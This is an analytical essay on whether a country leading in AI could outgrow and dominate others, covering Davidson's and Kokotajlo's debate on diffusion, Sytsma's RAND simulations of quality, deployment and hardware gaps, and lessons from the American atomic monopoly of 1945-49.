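Davidson finds diffusion the hardest objection to answer. Followers can copy technology that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the 20th century by adopting technology that already existed. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with more computing power. Followers can also buy a chip or a robot and take it apart.

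To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that make its own country richer. Each sale benefits the companies on both sides, but the buyer's country also learns how the product works. The selling company has little reason to care about that, especially if a competitor would make the sale instead.

Much of the new technology might be outside the leading country. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be most valuable if it could direct production in places like Germany. The first advanced robots might then come from German factories and build more robots there. If one American company controlled the AI, it could charge enough to keep most of the profit, but if several competed, the German manufacturers might keep most of it.

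Davidson therefore doubts that a country would outgrow the world by accident. He can imagine a small group seizing power, running the country with obedient AI systems and deliberately blocking exports. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China might do the same to the United States and its allies.

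We can add copying to the two-country example to see how fast it would have to be. Let g be the logarithm of A's output divided by B's, and suppose copying raises B's growth rate by c × g, so that B gains more when it is further behind. If r is the rate at which the economies are currently growing, a small gap changes at a rate of

(r − c) × g

Suppose c is 10 percent a year. The gap then shrinks by about 7 percent a year if the economies grow at 3 percent, but widens by about 20 percent a year if they grow at 30 percent. A rate of copying that easily keeps the gap from widening today could therefore be far too slow after AGI, unless copying speeds up as well.

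Daniel Kokotajlo had already argued that leaks and spying would speed up less than AI research. In a reply to Davidson, he extended the argument to copying products. If the leader's AI makes progress 100 times as fast, a rival's engineers would still need months to understand a new machine, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks should also become rarer once AI systems do the research, because hardly any people will know the secrets.

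Davidson answered that followers would use AI too. If AI makes inventing something 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, since the copier has a finished product to study. The two then realised that Davidson had assumed other countries had similarly good AI, while Kokotajlo had assumed they didn't.

Davidson accepts that a country six months behind might not be able to copy the leader quickly enough while AI software is improving fastest. But he expects those improvements to slow down eventually, and other countries would then get AI that is about as good. If building the robots and factories takes many more years, those countries would still have time to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could already have more than half of the useful economy by then.

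Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how quickly machines can build more machines. In his essay, Davidson estimates that the world's physical capital, such as factories and equipment, would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, a country with a quarter of the world's capital would need more than a year and a half to match the rest, even if the rest did not grow. A single company would need much faster growth. In Davidson's example, a company buys $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. To overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns in that time, its equipment would have to double every month. At one doubling a year, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. Davidson at first thought such speeds unlikely, but later found them more plausible because the company's AI would by then be much better than the first AGI.

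Even a country that outgrew the rest might not stay ahead. Once it reached the limits of technology, its growth would stop, and the others could catch up. Davidson suggests that it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If countries could claim these resources only in proportion to their share of world output, the leader would keep its advantage but not enlarge it. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, a country with 60 percent of world output might end up with over 90 percent of the resources.

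### A model with deployment and hardware

Davidson's formula tracks only output. Sytsma's RAND model separates three kinds of lead one country can have over another: better AI, wider use of AI across its economy (deployment), and more hardware to run it. Separating them makes it possible to work out when an early lead fades and when it grows.

Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in deployment, both measured as logarithms of ratios, so that zero means the two sides are equal. Once the head start is over, and as long as there is plenty of hardware, the gaps change according to

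dx/dt = λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z

The λs describe how each gap affects itself. A negative λ₁ means that followers copy better AI faster than the leader can use it to improve further, and a positive λ₁ means that better AI helps to build still better AI. The number β measures how much a country's AI improves through use, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. The gaps close only if

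λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

If both λs are negative, their sum is below zero and the outcome depends on the products. Each gap tends to shrink on its own, but each also widens the other, so the gaps close only if the shrinking is stronger than the widening.

Sytsma illustrates this with several made-up settings. In the *scaling wall*, AI stops improving much and followers catch up easily. In the *development flywheel*, followers also copy quickly, but using AI improves it a great deal. The last column of the table assumes that neither hardware nor investment holds the leader back, and that it starts 5 percent ahead in both quality and deployment, which makes its income 10 percent higher.

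| Setting | λ₁ and λ₂ | β and ρ | λ₁λ₂ | βρ | Leader's income after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.05, 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.005 | 1.04 times the follower's |
| Development flywheel | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 25 times the follower's |

So a small lead can become enormous even if AI can't improve itself and everyone copies the leader's technology. In the flywheel setting, the logarithm of the income ratio doubles about once a year, so the ratio grows faster than exponentially, as it did in the two-country example.

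In practice the leader would soon run short of chips, data centres or electricity. Its hardware then limits how much AI it can use, which seems as if it should help the follower. But the leader is richer, so it can build more hardware. If μ is the rate at which extra income leads to extra hardware and λ₃ is the hardware gap's effect on itself, the gap grows when

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

In the flywheel setting, μ is 0.1 and λ₃ is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The leader still pulls away, but the logarithm of the gap takes about four and a half years to double instead of one. Sytsma links a μ of 0.1 to spending an extra 10 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, a wartime level of effort. With the other numbers unchanged, the gap would close if that extra spending were below about 3.6 percent of GDP.

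### What the simulations can tell us

The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 2,024 of Sytsma's 4,000 runs, or 51 percent. About a fifth of the runs converged, and in others the gap grew so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged. The head start affects the initial size of the gap, and the feedback determines whether the gap then grows or shrinks. A two-year head start could put the leader as much as seven times ahead in quality, deployment or hardware before the feedback took over.

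Self-improving technology was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, or 96 percent. Reinvestment in hardware drove the gap in 80 of the other 82 runs, and the development flywheel drove it in two. According to Sytsma's short account of the work, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it.

These shares depend on the range chosen for λ₁, so they are not probabilities. λ₁ was drawn uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so the sampling alone made it positive in about 62.5 percent of runs, or about 2,500. Of those, 78 percent ended with a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who accepted everything else in the model but thought there was a 20 percent chance that AI progress will reinforce itself in this way would get an overall figure of about 20 percent instead of 51.

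The upper limit of 0.5 is also mostly an assumption. Sytsma got it by assuming that automated research would make AI software improve four times as fast, that half of this improvement would count towards the quality of a country's AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up would be unavailable to followers. If followers could copy nearly all of it, the limit would be much lower.

The model doesn't explicitly include trade between the two sides, so it can't be used to test Davidson's point about trading blocs. It also assumes that copying doesn't get relatively easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if copying did get easier, the gap might settle at a very high but finite level.

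### Slowing the leader down

Sytsma then took the runs that ended with a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond when the leader's income reached five times its own. Under *full-stack denial*, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supplies, which slows the leader's research and expansion. Under *ecosystem containment*, the follower tries to limit other countries' use of the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how often each response kept the gap below a hundredfold for the rest of the 20 years.

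| Response | With self-improving technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In the runs where technology improved itself, acting early helped more than acting forcefully. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps if it began early, but this share fell quickly as the follower waited. Sytsma concludes more generally that timing matters more than strength. That conclusion fits the other runs less well. In those, strong denial worked about three times as often as weak denial at the same fivefold gap, and starting strong denial a little later made little difference. The percentages for those runs also come from only about 80 cases.

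Denial works poorly against self-improving technology partly because Sytsma assumed that its effects are small. Medium denial lowers λ₁ by 0.04 and strong denial lowers it by 0.06, when λ₁ can be as high as 0.5. A policy that could halve the leader's rate of self-improvement might do much better. But a follower can use denial only if it supplies something essential to the leader, as the Netherlands does with chip-making machines.

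### What the United States gained from the atomic monopoly

Even if the leader's income were a hundred times that of other countries, we would still not know what it could make them do. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that experts and officials often compare superhuman AI with the atomic bomb and the years when only one country had it. The United States was that country from its first test on 16 July 1945 until its main rival, the Soviet Union, tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

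The United States didn't use its monopoly on the atomic bomb to dictate terms. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the last land and water routes between western Germany and the parts of Berlin that the United States, Britain and France occupied. Soviet leaders wanted to stop the three countries from creating a West German state, and they acted without waiting for the bomb they expected to have before long. The Western powers supplied the city by air until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

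One explanation is that the monopoly was much weaker than it looked. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on Soviet behaviour in these years, gives the number of American bombs.

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 American aircraft could carry atomic bombs, and these had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. An assembly crew of 39 needed nearly two days per bomb, and all the crews together could prepare two a day, so preparing 50 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack in late 1948, no bomber crew hit the target, and the typical miss was about three kilometres. The arsenal grew quickly, but mostly in the last two years of the monopoly.

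The Soviet Union's army also helped offset the American atomic bomb. It had 175 divisions, while in March 1949 the Western countries could muster about ten to meet an attack in Europe. American planners thought the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, or two by some estimates. The planners didn't expect atomic bombing alone to defeat the Soviet Union, so the United States would then have had to fight a long war to win Europe back.

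American leaders may also have had little reason to threaten anyone. *The Foundations of a New World Order*, a study of American policy at the start of the nuclear era, argues that a country that is secure and gaining power can be patient. Those leaders may have thought they had plenty of time, too. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* says the Soviet test surprised everyone, including people whose forecasts had been roughly right.

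The monopoly still had some value. *The Foundations of a New World Order* argues that the bomb let the United States end the war with Japan before Soviet troops could take part in an invasion, and so govern the country alone. The bomb also helped to sustain new alliances and a worldwide network of bases. The author admits that American policy would have changed a great deal after the war anyway, which makes the bomb's own effect hard to measure.

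The bomb also saved money. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) describes how Defense Secretary James Forrestal accepted "a calculated risk" by holding down military spending to help pay for Western Europe's recovery. He relied partly on the bomb to deter an attack in the meantime.

Soviet leaders were careful during the blockade, too. They let the supply planes through, didn't jam their radar and kept working with Western officials to manage the air traffic. They also allowed some trade between West Berlin and the surrounding Soviet zone. When the airlift succeeded, they accepted defeat instead of escalating, and the creation of the West German state went ahead. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to fear of the bomb, though it concedes there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed the bomb in decisions about Berlin.

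The American nuclear monopoly seems to have been better at deterring a Soviet attack than at winning concessions from the Soviet Union. It also gave Stalin a strong reason to build his own bomb, and he ordered a crash programme as soon as the war was over, despite the poor state of the Soviet economy. After the 1949 test, he said that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or so later, the Americans might have used theirs on the Soviet Union.

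A country that leads in AI could have some of the same problems, because it would need time to turn better models into weapons and factories. But AI might speed up the work of building on the lead, whereas a bomb can't help design the next one. The leader could also profit from AI every day without threatening anyone, while Truman hoped never to use the bomb again.

Today's leader would also face rivals that already have nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised this objection with Davidson. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country, because both could threaten terrible damage in return. On this view, even a far larger economic gap would bring little extra power as long as the weaker side could still strike back.

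Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked this. He replied that a country so far ahead economically would also be far ahead in technology, and would probably find a way to disable its rivals' weapons. Until it did, those rivals could still use their weapons, and they would have a strong reason to act before they lost that ability.
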